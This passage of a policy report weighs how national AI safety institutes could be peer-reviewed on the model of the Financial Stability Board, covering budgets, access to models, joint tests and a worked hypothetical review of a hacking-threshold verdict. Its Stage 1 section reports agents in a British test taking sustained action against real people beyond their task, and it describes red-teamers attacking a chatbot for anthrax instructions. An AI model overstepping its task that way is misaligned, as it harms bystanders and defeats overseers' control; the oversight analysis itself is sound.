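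Public follow-up is the easiest condition for the FSB to copy, since it needs no new powers. The FSB should set the follow-up date when it publishes the report, and the authority under review should not be able to move it. Japan's postponement would have been more embarrassing if the IAEA had kept a public list of overdue missions.

An outside consequence is the hardest to create. The FATF's lists influence banks because governments punish banks for handling dirty money, so the consequence that outsiders impose depends on the members' own laws. The FSB's members could do something similar. For example, a supervisor could require more local capital from a foreign bank's subsidiary if the bank's home country has no credible way to fund the bank's rescue. Creditors might also charge such a bank more after reading the FSB's October 2026 grades, though it is too early to tell.

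Two systems are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as they differ in other ways. Many of the countries on the FATF's lists are small or poor and need foreign capital, whereas Japan in 2007 was rich and had decades of experience with nuclear power. A wealthy government with a confident regulator would be hard to discipline through any peer review.

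## What there would be to review in a national AI safety institute

Most national AI safety institutes are government laboratories without regulatory powers, so they cannot license a developer, fine it or keep a model off the market. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Office is also a regulator. A review of an institute without these powers would mainly examine how well it tests and whether it reports its findings honestly.

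### Britain

The British government founded its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. On its website, the institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they attacked it with their own algorithm.

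Companies give the institute access voluntarily. It also advises them, and according to its website this close contact lets it support their safety decisions. This advice is useful, but it means the institute helps improve some of the models it later judges. A reviewer would have to check whether the institute tests safeguards suggested by its own staff as hard as it tests others.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. Taylor describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has reason to be careful about supporting rules they dislike.

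### The United States

The American centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously in June to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than Britain spends, but withdrew it.

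CAISI is small, but on paper it has good access to companies' models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists two kinds of work in the center's mandate. CAISSI is to evaluate dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A team reviewing CAISSI should ask for a case in which these two aims conflicted. The reviewers of Japan's nuclear regulator failed to ask for such a case in 2007.

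The centre has also been unstable. ABC News reported that the government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials there. Some hope this will bring the centre money and influence, while critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies.

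A review of CAISSI alone would also miss an important part of American testing. CAISSI leads the unclassified evaluations, but the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Developers can let the government examine these "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The threshold is classified, and the order may not be read as allowing a compulsory licence.

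The White House finalised the voluntary framework for these tests by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later that month the president agreed a voluntary safety pact with leading companies. The administration has not explained how it will monitor their compliance.

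### The European Union and smaller institutes

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, though many of them work on research funding and other matters unrelated to testing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order changes. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so a reviewer would probably find few closed cases to read.

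Other governments run smaller operations. Japan placed its institute inside a public agency for information technology in 2024 and gave it a few dozen staff. Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. South Korea put its own inside a state research institute, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the safety institute a legal basis. France has existing bodies work together under the name INESIA and did not create a new agency.

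| Body | Legal basis | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel or block | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government decision; part of a ministry | By agreement | None | Research, trend reports, testing software |
| United States (CAISSI) | Government decision; bill in Congress | By agreement with five developers | None | Guidance; model assessments until 2026 |
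| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act | The Commission can demand access to evaluate | Yes, through the Commission | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| Japan | Government decision | No legal right | None | Guides to testing |
| Canada | Government decision | No legal right | None | Research and advice for evaluators |
| Singapore | Government decision; hosted by a university | No legal right | None | Joint test reports, advice on testing |

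The differences between the institutes in the table complicate any common review. Reviewers could ask the AI Office how it uses its legal powers, but that question hardly applies to the others. A question about access to models before release would favour the British and American institutes, whose governments have the closest ties to the leading developers.

### The network and its joint tests

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which its members founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it around the time of a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name matches the network's narrower focus on the science of measurement.

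Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, as listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China and India, both FSB members, are absent. China's absence matters more, because Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download. The FSB, by comparison, consults about 70 non-member jurisdictions through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

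The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published the results of three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, languages and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. Members recorded their methods and ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. In its report, the network concentrated on how differences in method had affected the results.

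The February 2025 exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Members tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, and so did the reliability of the AI judge. This matters to a reviewer because an institute that relies on an AI judge alone might declare a model safe in a language in which the judge is unreliable.

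In July 2025 the network turned to testing agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects of the tests as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The organisers again wanted to learn how to run such tests more than to rank the models.

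It is therefore hard to tell how far the institutes agree. The network designed the exercises for learning, and in the first one members helped debug one another's code and analysed the results together. A fair comparison would require each institute to test alone and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. The United States is also missing from the published participant lists for both 2025 exercises, although most leading developers are American.

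A Chinese model allows a better comparison. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with downloadable weights in June 2026, and both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated it. The British institute found that on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Reviewers could download GLM-5.2, repeat both institutes' tests and look for the causes of any difference. They wouldn't need any company's permission, and they could do it years later.

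### What a reviewer could measure them against

FSB reviewers can draw on international principles for bank supervisors that date from 1997. These set out what a supervisor must have, including independence, legal powers and enough staff. No group of states has agreed on anything similar for AI safety institutes. The available documents deal mostly with developers or with testing methods.

| Candidate standard | Who has agreed to it | Value for reviewing an institute |
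|---|---|---|
| Network's best practice on automated evaluation (2026) | The network's ten members | Good for checking how an institute designed and recorded a test |
| US threshold for hacking ability | US agencies only | None for foreign reviewers, since it is secret |
| Seoul summit statement on AI risks (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Slight, because they agreed to work on risk thresholds and set none |
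| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU members adopted the Act; companies may sign the code | Useful for the AI Office only |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | National standards bodies | Slight, since it is for organisations that develop or use AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025, on testing laboratories | National standards bodies | Good on competence, silent on AI |

The most usable of these is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable benchmarks, keep conditions comparable and record what happened. The members wrote it for outside evaluators, but an institute could hardly object if reviewers applied its own advice to it. The guidance has two large gaps as a standard for reviews. Members still have to agree on further advice about agents,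 and a method for measuring an ability does not determine how much of that ability is dangerous.

The guidance also covers capability elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give, which heavily affects test results. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows 10 attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one that allows 100 has an 87 per cent chance. Both may work carefully and still give their ministers opposite advice. An institute with one-eighth of another's budget will often have to stop sooner, so a reviewer should treat the money spent on each test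 as part of the evidence.

The institutes have begun to publish views on their own conduct, and some of these would make good review questions. The French institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision a test is meant to inform and the results that would change it. Reviewers could ask any institute to name a decision that one of its tests had changed. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. However, each of these essays is by a single member, and the secrecy around the American threshold shows how far practice differs.

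Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials use the standard ISO/IEC 17025 to prove their competence. It requires impartial staff, validated methods, an estimate of uncertainty where relevant, and comparison with other laboratories where possible. An inspector could already apply most of these requirements to an AI institute. An inspection would expose poor records or an untested method, but an institute could pass while measuring the wrong risks.

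The biggest gap is in risk thresholds. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies promised to set their own limits for intolerable risk, and they also define their own risk levels under the EU's code of practice. If two institutes find that a model can help a novice with half the steps towards a biological weapon, one may call that acceptable and the other alarming. A reviewer would have no agreed text for deciding which of them was wrong.

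### How the work differs from bank supervision

A bank supervisor has legal power over every bank in its country, so it can demand information that a bank withholds and impose a penalty. Most AI institutes could only ask again. A reviewer should consider this when judging failure, because an institute that missed a dangerous ability in a model may never have received the model, or may have had it for only three days. The fault could then lie with the government for not giving the institute the power to demand access.

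Voluntary access also gives an institute a reason for leniency that bank supervisors do not have. A bank cannot end its supervision because it dislikes a critical letter, but a developer could respond to a harsh evaluation by sharing its next model later or with fewer details. The institute's managers could worry about this even if the developer never threatened it. Reviewers would want to compare the testers' first drafts with what the institute told ministers and the public, to see whether any findings had been softened.

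Having few developers makes an institute's work easier to review thoroughly but harder to report on anonymously. Germany's supervisor oversees well over a thousand banks, so outside reviewers can see only a sample of its work. CAISSI has agreements with five developers, so a review team could plausibly read the complete file on every model the institute tested in a year. But removing company names from the report wouldn't protect them, because if it said that the institute had overlooked a flaw in an unreleased model, journalists could identify the developer in a few guesses.

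Confidentiality is harder to manage for other reasons too. Bank supervisors in different countries have exchanged confidential data for decades under established agreements. AI institutes see only what their contracts with developers allow, and the American order adds nondisclosure and intellectual property conditions to access. A reviewer from a foreign institute would also work for a government with its own interest in advanced AI, so developers may worry more about what the reviewer learns than banks do about what a visiting supervisor learns.

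In one respect, though, AI institutes are easier to review than bank supervisors. A reviewer cannot rerun a supervisor's decision to leave a weak bank alone, but much of an institute's work consists of experiments, which others can repeat if the institute has kept the model, the questions and the logs. The British institute gives away Inspect, its main testing software. Experiments on downloadable models are the easiest to repeat, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or change it without notice.

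### Proposals for an international body

Several authors have proposed international institutions that would cover some of the same subjects. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, borrowed most directly from finance in their 2023 essay *The AI Power Paradox*. They called for a Geotechnology Stability Board that would try to prevent AI crises and contain those that happened, with support from national regulators and standard setters. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which they compared to banks too important to fail. They argued that the board, with governments behind it, could stop companies from escaping to lenient jurisdictions.

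The comparison fails at the national level. The FSB coordinates authorities that already have power over banks at home, so an agreement among them can change what banks do. Most members of a board of today's AI institutes could not give a company an order. The board would also lack the agreed standards that FSB members check each other against, and companies with a place in its discussions would probably try to soften its findings. Such a board would make more sense once more countries have regulators like the AI Office.

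*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a standards organisation, a body to widen access to AI, and a joint research project on safety. The standards organisation is closest to the FSB, as it would help governments put common rules into practice and might monitor whether they did. Separating these tasks helps because a government may accept scientific advice from a body it would never allow to inspect its regulators. The paper also acknowledges that it would be hard to persuade states to take part and to keep standards up to date. The existing network does a little of the first two jobs, but it does not check whether its members follow the guidance they write.

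The most far-reaching proposal is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions whose oversight of AI met minimum standards. Countries would then ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions important inputs such as advanced chips. These trade restrictions would supply the outside consequence that FSB reviews lack, much as the money laundering lists do.

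The scheme could put pressure on small jurisdictions that want to attract developers, but it would be weakest against the countries where the most capable models come from. Critics see the same weakness in those lists. Many countries depend on American models, so a certifier that failed the United States would be asking them to give up tools their companies use every day. The 2026 executive order leaves little mandatory oversight to certify. Customs officers would also struggle to establish which model had helped design a product.

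In October 2026 Mingyan Liu suggested a review within one country, an outside check on the NSA's secret benchmarks, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. She objects that the same agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. She would have federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies kept the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take more time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

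Her plan would solve the problem of secrecy better than any foreign review, since the assessors could read classified material. They would be independent of the developers, which do not pay them, but less independent of the NSA, because their centres depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Foreign peers could criticise the NSA without risking their budgets, but the agency would never show them the benchmarks.

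The FSB is unlikely to fill the gap, since its mandate is financial stability. In August 2026, Bailey warned G20 ministers about the risks of the most advanced AI models, and the FSB has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. If its members agree on those practices, a thematic review could cover them. That review would examine how authorities oversee the use of AI in finance, but it would not examine the national AI safety institutes.

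## Running a peer review of an AI safety institute

The national AI safety institutes test models together and write joint guidance, but they do not yet review one another. If they copied the FSB's procedure, they would have to speed it up, because developers replace their models within weeks. They would also need evidence that governments and companies want to keep secret.

### A hypothetical case

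Suppose the ten members of the institutes' international network have agreed on a danger threshold for hacking. A model reaches the threshold if it breaks into a well-defended company network, without human help, in at least 10 per cent of attempts. One medium-sized member (the host institute) tests a new American model before its release. The model fails in all 20 attempts, and the host announces that the model does not reach the threshold. Several governments rely on this verdict and let their ministries use the model. A team from other institutes then reviews how the host reached its verdict.

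The case is easier than reality in one respect, since no such threshold exists. The table follows the FSB's five stages.

| FSB stage | Decision | Choice in the example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prioritisation | One verdict or the whole institute? | One verdict, chosen by lot | 1 week |
| 2. Preparation | Who reviews, and against what? | Five experts; the threshold and the host's own test plan | 2 weeks |
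| 3. Consultation | What may they see? | All logs, the exact model version, new tests on the host's premises | 5 weeks |
| 4. Evaluation | Who may change the text? | The host corrects facts; the team decides | 2 weeks |
| 5. Follow-up | Who checks? | A member of the team, in public, after 3 and 12 months | Ongoing |

### Stage 1: one verdict or the whole institute

A review of the whole institute could cover its budget, its independence and the safety of its own laboratory. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a laboratory safety failure in which AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring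 tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, another British agency, supported the work, but foreign reviewers could have given a more independent opinion on whether the changes were enough.

But a team that asks about everything will mostly read policies. A team reviewing a single verdict has to look at what particular people did with a particular model. FSB teams seldom manage to look at a bank in that way. In the example, the organisers therefore review one verdict and leave laboratory safety to a separate review.

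The reviewers choose only among verdicts that a model is below a threshold. If an institute wrongly calls a model dangerous, the developer will complain immediately, but nobody has the same incentive to challenge a wrong reassurance. These reassurances are also hard to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. For example, when developers claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

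The host issued four verdicts of this kind in the past year, and the organisers draw one by lot so the host cannot choose its best work for review.

### Stage 2: finding reviewers without ties

The terms of reference list the threshold, the test plan the host wrote beforehand, and the network's guidance on automated tests. They could also draw on AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis, and openness about methods.

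Finding a review team is harder. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) categorised what each of the ten institutes did in the network's three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran models but did not lead a test. The researchers found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them. The published record does not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

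Eight institutes are therefore known to have run models in a joint test. If the host is one of them, seven remain. The organisers exclude the American centre because the developer is American, which leaves six, including one French institute and one that belongs to the EU. A team of five would need someone from almost every eligible institute. Excluding the Americans also deprives the team of the centre with the most agreements with developers.

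Individual reviewers may also have ties to the developer. In the example, nobody can serve as a reviewer if they have worked for the developer in the past two years, own its shares or are negotiating a job there, and the report lists every declared interest. BaFin's trouble with employees who traded in Wirecard securities shows why the rule covers shares. Institutes have ties too. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind, so a British expert would be a poor choice to review a verdict on a Google model.

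The FSB Handbook allows for a standing roster of experts on topics that several country reviews will cover. AI institutes would benefit more from such a roster, because its members could complete security clearances and conflict checks before a review starts. Otherwise these checks alone could take longer than the ten weeks in the example.

### Stage 3: logs, versions and the model itself

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* says that members plan to share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". A reviewer cannot demand a log on that basis, so the host's contract with the developer needs a clause that lets named reviewers see the evidence later.

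| Evidence | What it can show | Likely objection | Arrangement in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan, dated before the test | Whether the host changed its criteria after seeing results | None | The host publishes it |
| Complete logs of all attempts | Crashes, wrong scores, attempts cut short | They may contain attack methods | Reviewers read them in a secure room |
| Exact model version | Whether the host tested the model that the developer released | Trade secrets; the developer retires old versions | The developer keeps a copy for a year |
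| Use of the model | Whether better methods raise the score | Theft or leaks | The host runs the reviewers' tests on its own systems |
| Secret intelligence on attackers | Whether the simulated network is realistic | National security | One reviewer with clearance reads it |

This is generous by current standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside assessors can only send a model questions and read its answers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm developers' safety claims, but only "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy at 10 per cent on having third parties replicate its evaluations.

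Reviewers will still be unable to see some evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for scientific papers, which would also work here. Authors publish what they safely can and show sensitive material to reviewers in confidence. If they cannot do even that, they must weaken the claim and may no longer use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. In the example, a team that cannot see essential evidence must therefore rate the verdict "not verified", so the host cannot pass the review by withholding the file.

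In the example, the team finds from the logs that the testing software crashed in 3 of the 20 attempts before the model had finished, which leaves 17 valid failures. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 17 per cent chance of failing 17 times in a row (0.9<sup>17</sup> ≈ 0.17). The host would have needed 29 valid failures to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. The team also finds that the developer changed the model nine days before release and did not send the host the new version. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers frequently update models without renewing testers' access.

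The team asks for 60 new attempts on the released version, and one succeeds. A model at the threshold would have one success or none only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the host's verdict was probably right, although its original evidence did not support it.

### Stage 4: who may edit the report

A review with this result tests the editing rules. The team writes that the evidence was insufficient when the host announced its verdict, and that later tests supported the verdict. The host would like the report to say that the reviewers confirmed its verdict, which is true but omits what the host most needs to change. If the members seek consensus, as the FSB does, they might settle on a sentence about "further strengthening" the evidence.

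In the example, three parties therefore have ten working days to comment, each on limited grounds. The host may correct factual errors if it supplies a document. The developer may mark trade secrets. The host country's security authorities may remove details that would help an attacker, and the reviewer who has clearance verifies that they removed nothing else. The team decides on all other changes and publishes a list of them and the number of security deletions. Any reviewer may add a signed dissent.

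The other institutes may comment in an annex but do not vote on the text. This keeps them from weakening the wording, but the report loses some authority, because a government can dismiss a report by five experts more easily than one that its own representatives have approved.

### Stage 5: who follows up

The team recommends that the host make at least 30 valid attempts against this threshold, count crashed attempts separately, and retest a model if it changes before release. Three months later, and again after a year, the host publishes a note on what it has done, and one of the reviewers checks the evidence and adds a short comment.

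Following up a review is easier with AI safety institutes than with bank supervisors. An FSB team may have to wait years for another bank to fail before it can see whether a supervisor acts sooner. An AI institute will probably issue another verdict within months, and the reviewer can count the attempts. Britain currently coordinates the network, so another member would have to organise the follow-up to a review of the British institute.

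### Time and staff

An FSB country review takes six to nine months. Between October 2025 and June 2026, seven models in succession took the top position on the research group Epoch AI's index of overall language model ability. The intervals between them ranged from 23 to 56 days and averaged 41. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the major releases of seven developers up to mid-July 2026.

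| Releases counted | Average interval | Number during a review of 6–9 months |
|---|---|---|
| New leader on Epoch AI's index | 41 days | 4–7 |
| OpenAI's major models, 2026 | 35 days | 5–8 |
| Anthropic's major models, 2026 | 29 days | 6–9 |
| Seven developers together, 2026 | 8 days | 23–34 |

The last row exaggerates the problem, because it includes models that were never the most capable. The first row is the best guide for a reviewer interested in new dangers. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. If an FSB-style review began on the day a leading model appeared, another model would therefore almost certainly overtake that model before the review ended.

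The next model can also be far more dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off, did so in every completed run. Even a careful review of a verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have shown how much risk its successors posed.

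The institutes can work quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model, came out one week after the model's release. The ten-week review in the example is much slower, but the lead would change only once or twice in that time.

The five reviewers each spend half their time on the review for ten weeks, a total of 25 person-weeks, which is within the FSB's range of 15 to 30. The host might need another 10 person-weeks to answer questions and run the new tests. Each reviewer's institute gives up five weeks of one person's time. At 44 working weeks a year, that is 0.1 per cent of the working time of the British institute's 100 or so technical staff, and 0.4 per cent for an institute with 30.

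The cost depends mainly on how many verdicts the network wants to review. At the recent pace, about nine models a year overtake the previous leader.

| Programme | Reviews a year | Reviewers' person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten institutes once in eight years, at FSB staffing | 1.25 | 19–38 | Less than 1 |
| One verdict a year from each of ten institutes | 10 | 250 | 6 |
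| Verdicts by two institutes on all nine leading models | 18 | 450 | 10 |
| The same 18 verdicts, in short reviews of 6 person-weeks | 18 | 108 | 2–3 |

Ten full-time reviewers equal one-tenth of the British institute's technical staff, which is a lot to take away from testing. The headcount also understates the burden, because most of the work would fall on the few specialists who can build and run difficult hacking tests, and their own institutes need them whenever a new model appears.

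### Why reviews might discipline an institute

Professional model testers care what other testers think of their work, so an institute that expects peers to read its files has a reason to work carefully even when nobody outside is likely to notice. Some institutes already follow habits that a reviewer would look for. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the American centre chose its tests before seeing the Chinese model's results. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty setup, and gave likely reasons why its own scores on a programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the leading American models, whereas the centre put it eight months behind.

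But professional pride has limits, because a tester may know that 17 attempts are too few and still lose the argument with a director who has promised the minister an answer by Friday. Institutes also share tools, not just standards. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes, including the American one, use Britain's testing software, Inspect. If a weakness in Inspect makes a model look harmless, reviewers who use the same software may repeat the mistake.

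A review could also expose a lack of money. In the example, the host may have stopped after 20 attempts because only one of its engineers could run the test. The reviewers can then write that the host needs a second engineer to support such verdicts, a finding that a finance ministry can understand and a legislator can quote. But a minister could instead tell the institute to issue fewer verdicts, so the recommendation should also name the tests that the institute will have to drop without a second engineer.

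Directors under political pressure might gain most from peer review. A minister who wants a popular model declared safe can overrule the director in private with little risk. The risk grows if foreign experts may later compare the testers' draft with the public statement, and the director can give that as a reason to refuse. This protection would be valuable at the American centre, given fears of White House interference.

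However, a government determined to suppress a finding can refuse the review or classify the file. Japan's nuclear regulator kept postponing its follow-up mission and didn't have to refuse it outright. Reviews would therefore protect a director only against moderate pressure from a government that doesn't want to be seen refusing one.

### Why they might not

The most basic objection is that reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. The guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automated tests. It explicitly leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. It also excludes the interpretation of results, the step from a score to a verdict.

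Three published estimates of how far the best downloadable models lag behind closed ones differ, though they may all be right, since they measured different things. The American centre's figure of eight months covered five fields, including mathematics. The British institute's figure of four to seven months covered only hacking, where the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and a newer Chinese model. Ministers could choose whichever estimate suits them, such as eight months if they want reassurance or four if they want stricter rules.

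Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by holding an institute to its own plan. They can check whether it set its criteria in advance, followed them and claimed no more than its results supported. None of this requires an international threshold. An institute with a lax plan would pass, but the plan would be public and others could criticise it.

The shortage of peers is harder to overcome. If the same six institutes supply all the reviewers, they will meet constantly and soon review one another, which encourages the leniency that UN data show between friendly states. The network could also draw reviewers from universities and private testing firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation body certify testing firms, and the network could choose from those. But many of these firms may want work from the developers, so they would need stricter conflict-of-interest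 rules than civil servants do. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant in joint tests direct access to the models and a part of the work to lead, which would slowly enlarge the pool of reviewers.

Rivalry between states can block a review, even among allies. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

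Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. But a government that can cut off an ally's access for 17 days can also stop foreign reviewers from reading a log. Reviews after a model's release are less exposed to this risk, because the public already has the model and less about it remains secret. Reviewers could also review only downloadable models, but these are several months behind the most capable ones.

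Critics can also point out that a bad report on an institute costs nobody money, unlike a listing for money laundering. But other governments use the institute's verdicts and can stop using them. Developers would then have to go through more tests elsewhere, so they might press the host government to test more carefully. They might also press the other governments to ask fewer questions.

Finally, reports may arrive too late. A nine-month review is too slow to decide whether people should use a particular model. The delay matters less if the purpose is to improve the next verdict, since a habit of making too few attempts will carry over from one model to another. A late report is also useful for downloadable models, which people can keep using for years.

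On balance, the critics are right that a review copied unchanged from the FSB would take too long, contain no ratings and have no consequences. A different design could address their objections about timing and consequences, but their objections about standards and rivalry would remain because those problems depend on governments.

### Design changes and what they cost

The table compares five changes. The figures for staff time are rough estimates, based on the hypothetical case.

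| Change | Failure it should cure | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-test by a second institute | Reviewers accept the host's methods | About 8 person-weeks, computing, a second grant of access |
| Published rating | Vague or softened conclusions | About 1 person-week, more disputes |
| Short review after each major verdict | Reports arrive too late | About 6 person-weeks, less depth |
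| Public follow-up notes | Recommendations disappear | About 1 person-week a year |
| Other states stop relying on the verdict | A bad report has no consequence | Repeated tests, diplomatic friction |

**Blind re-testing.** The reviewers in the example knew that the host had found nothing, so they might have been satisfied too soon. In a blind re-test, a second institute receives the same model and threshold but not the first result. Both institutes send their findings to a third party, which opens them together.

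If each institute makes 20 valid attempts, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would fail every attempt at both institutes only 1.5 per cent of the time. But the host could achieve the same by making 40 attempts itself. A second institute is worth the cost only if its staff use different instructions, tools and ideas about how to attack the network. At least part of the re-test should therefore run on different software from the host's. Computing is probably a small part of the bill. If an attempt uses 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) at $10 per million, 60 attempts cost $30,000. Persuading the developer to give a second government access may be much harder than paying for the computing.

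Published ratings would need only four grades: supported, supported after further tests, not supported and not verified. The host in the example would receive the second grade, so it could not credibly announce that the reviewers had simply confirmed its work. Each grade should apply to one verdict rather than the whole institute, because a team that has read one file knows little about the others. Ratings would make hosts argue harder over the text, and they can reward the wrong thing, as when TEPCO received a top grade for safety culture shortly before the Fukushima accident. The criteria should therefore cover the number of valid attempts and the model version, which a host cannot improve with a training course.

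A short review, with three reviewers each working for two weeks, could finish within 30 days, before the next model typically takes the lead. It would have caught the crashed attempts, the small sample and the change of version in the example, because all three are visible in the records. It would probably have missed a poor method of attack, which only new tests reveal. The network could combine short reviews of all major verdicts with one or two full reviews a year, chosen at random.

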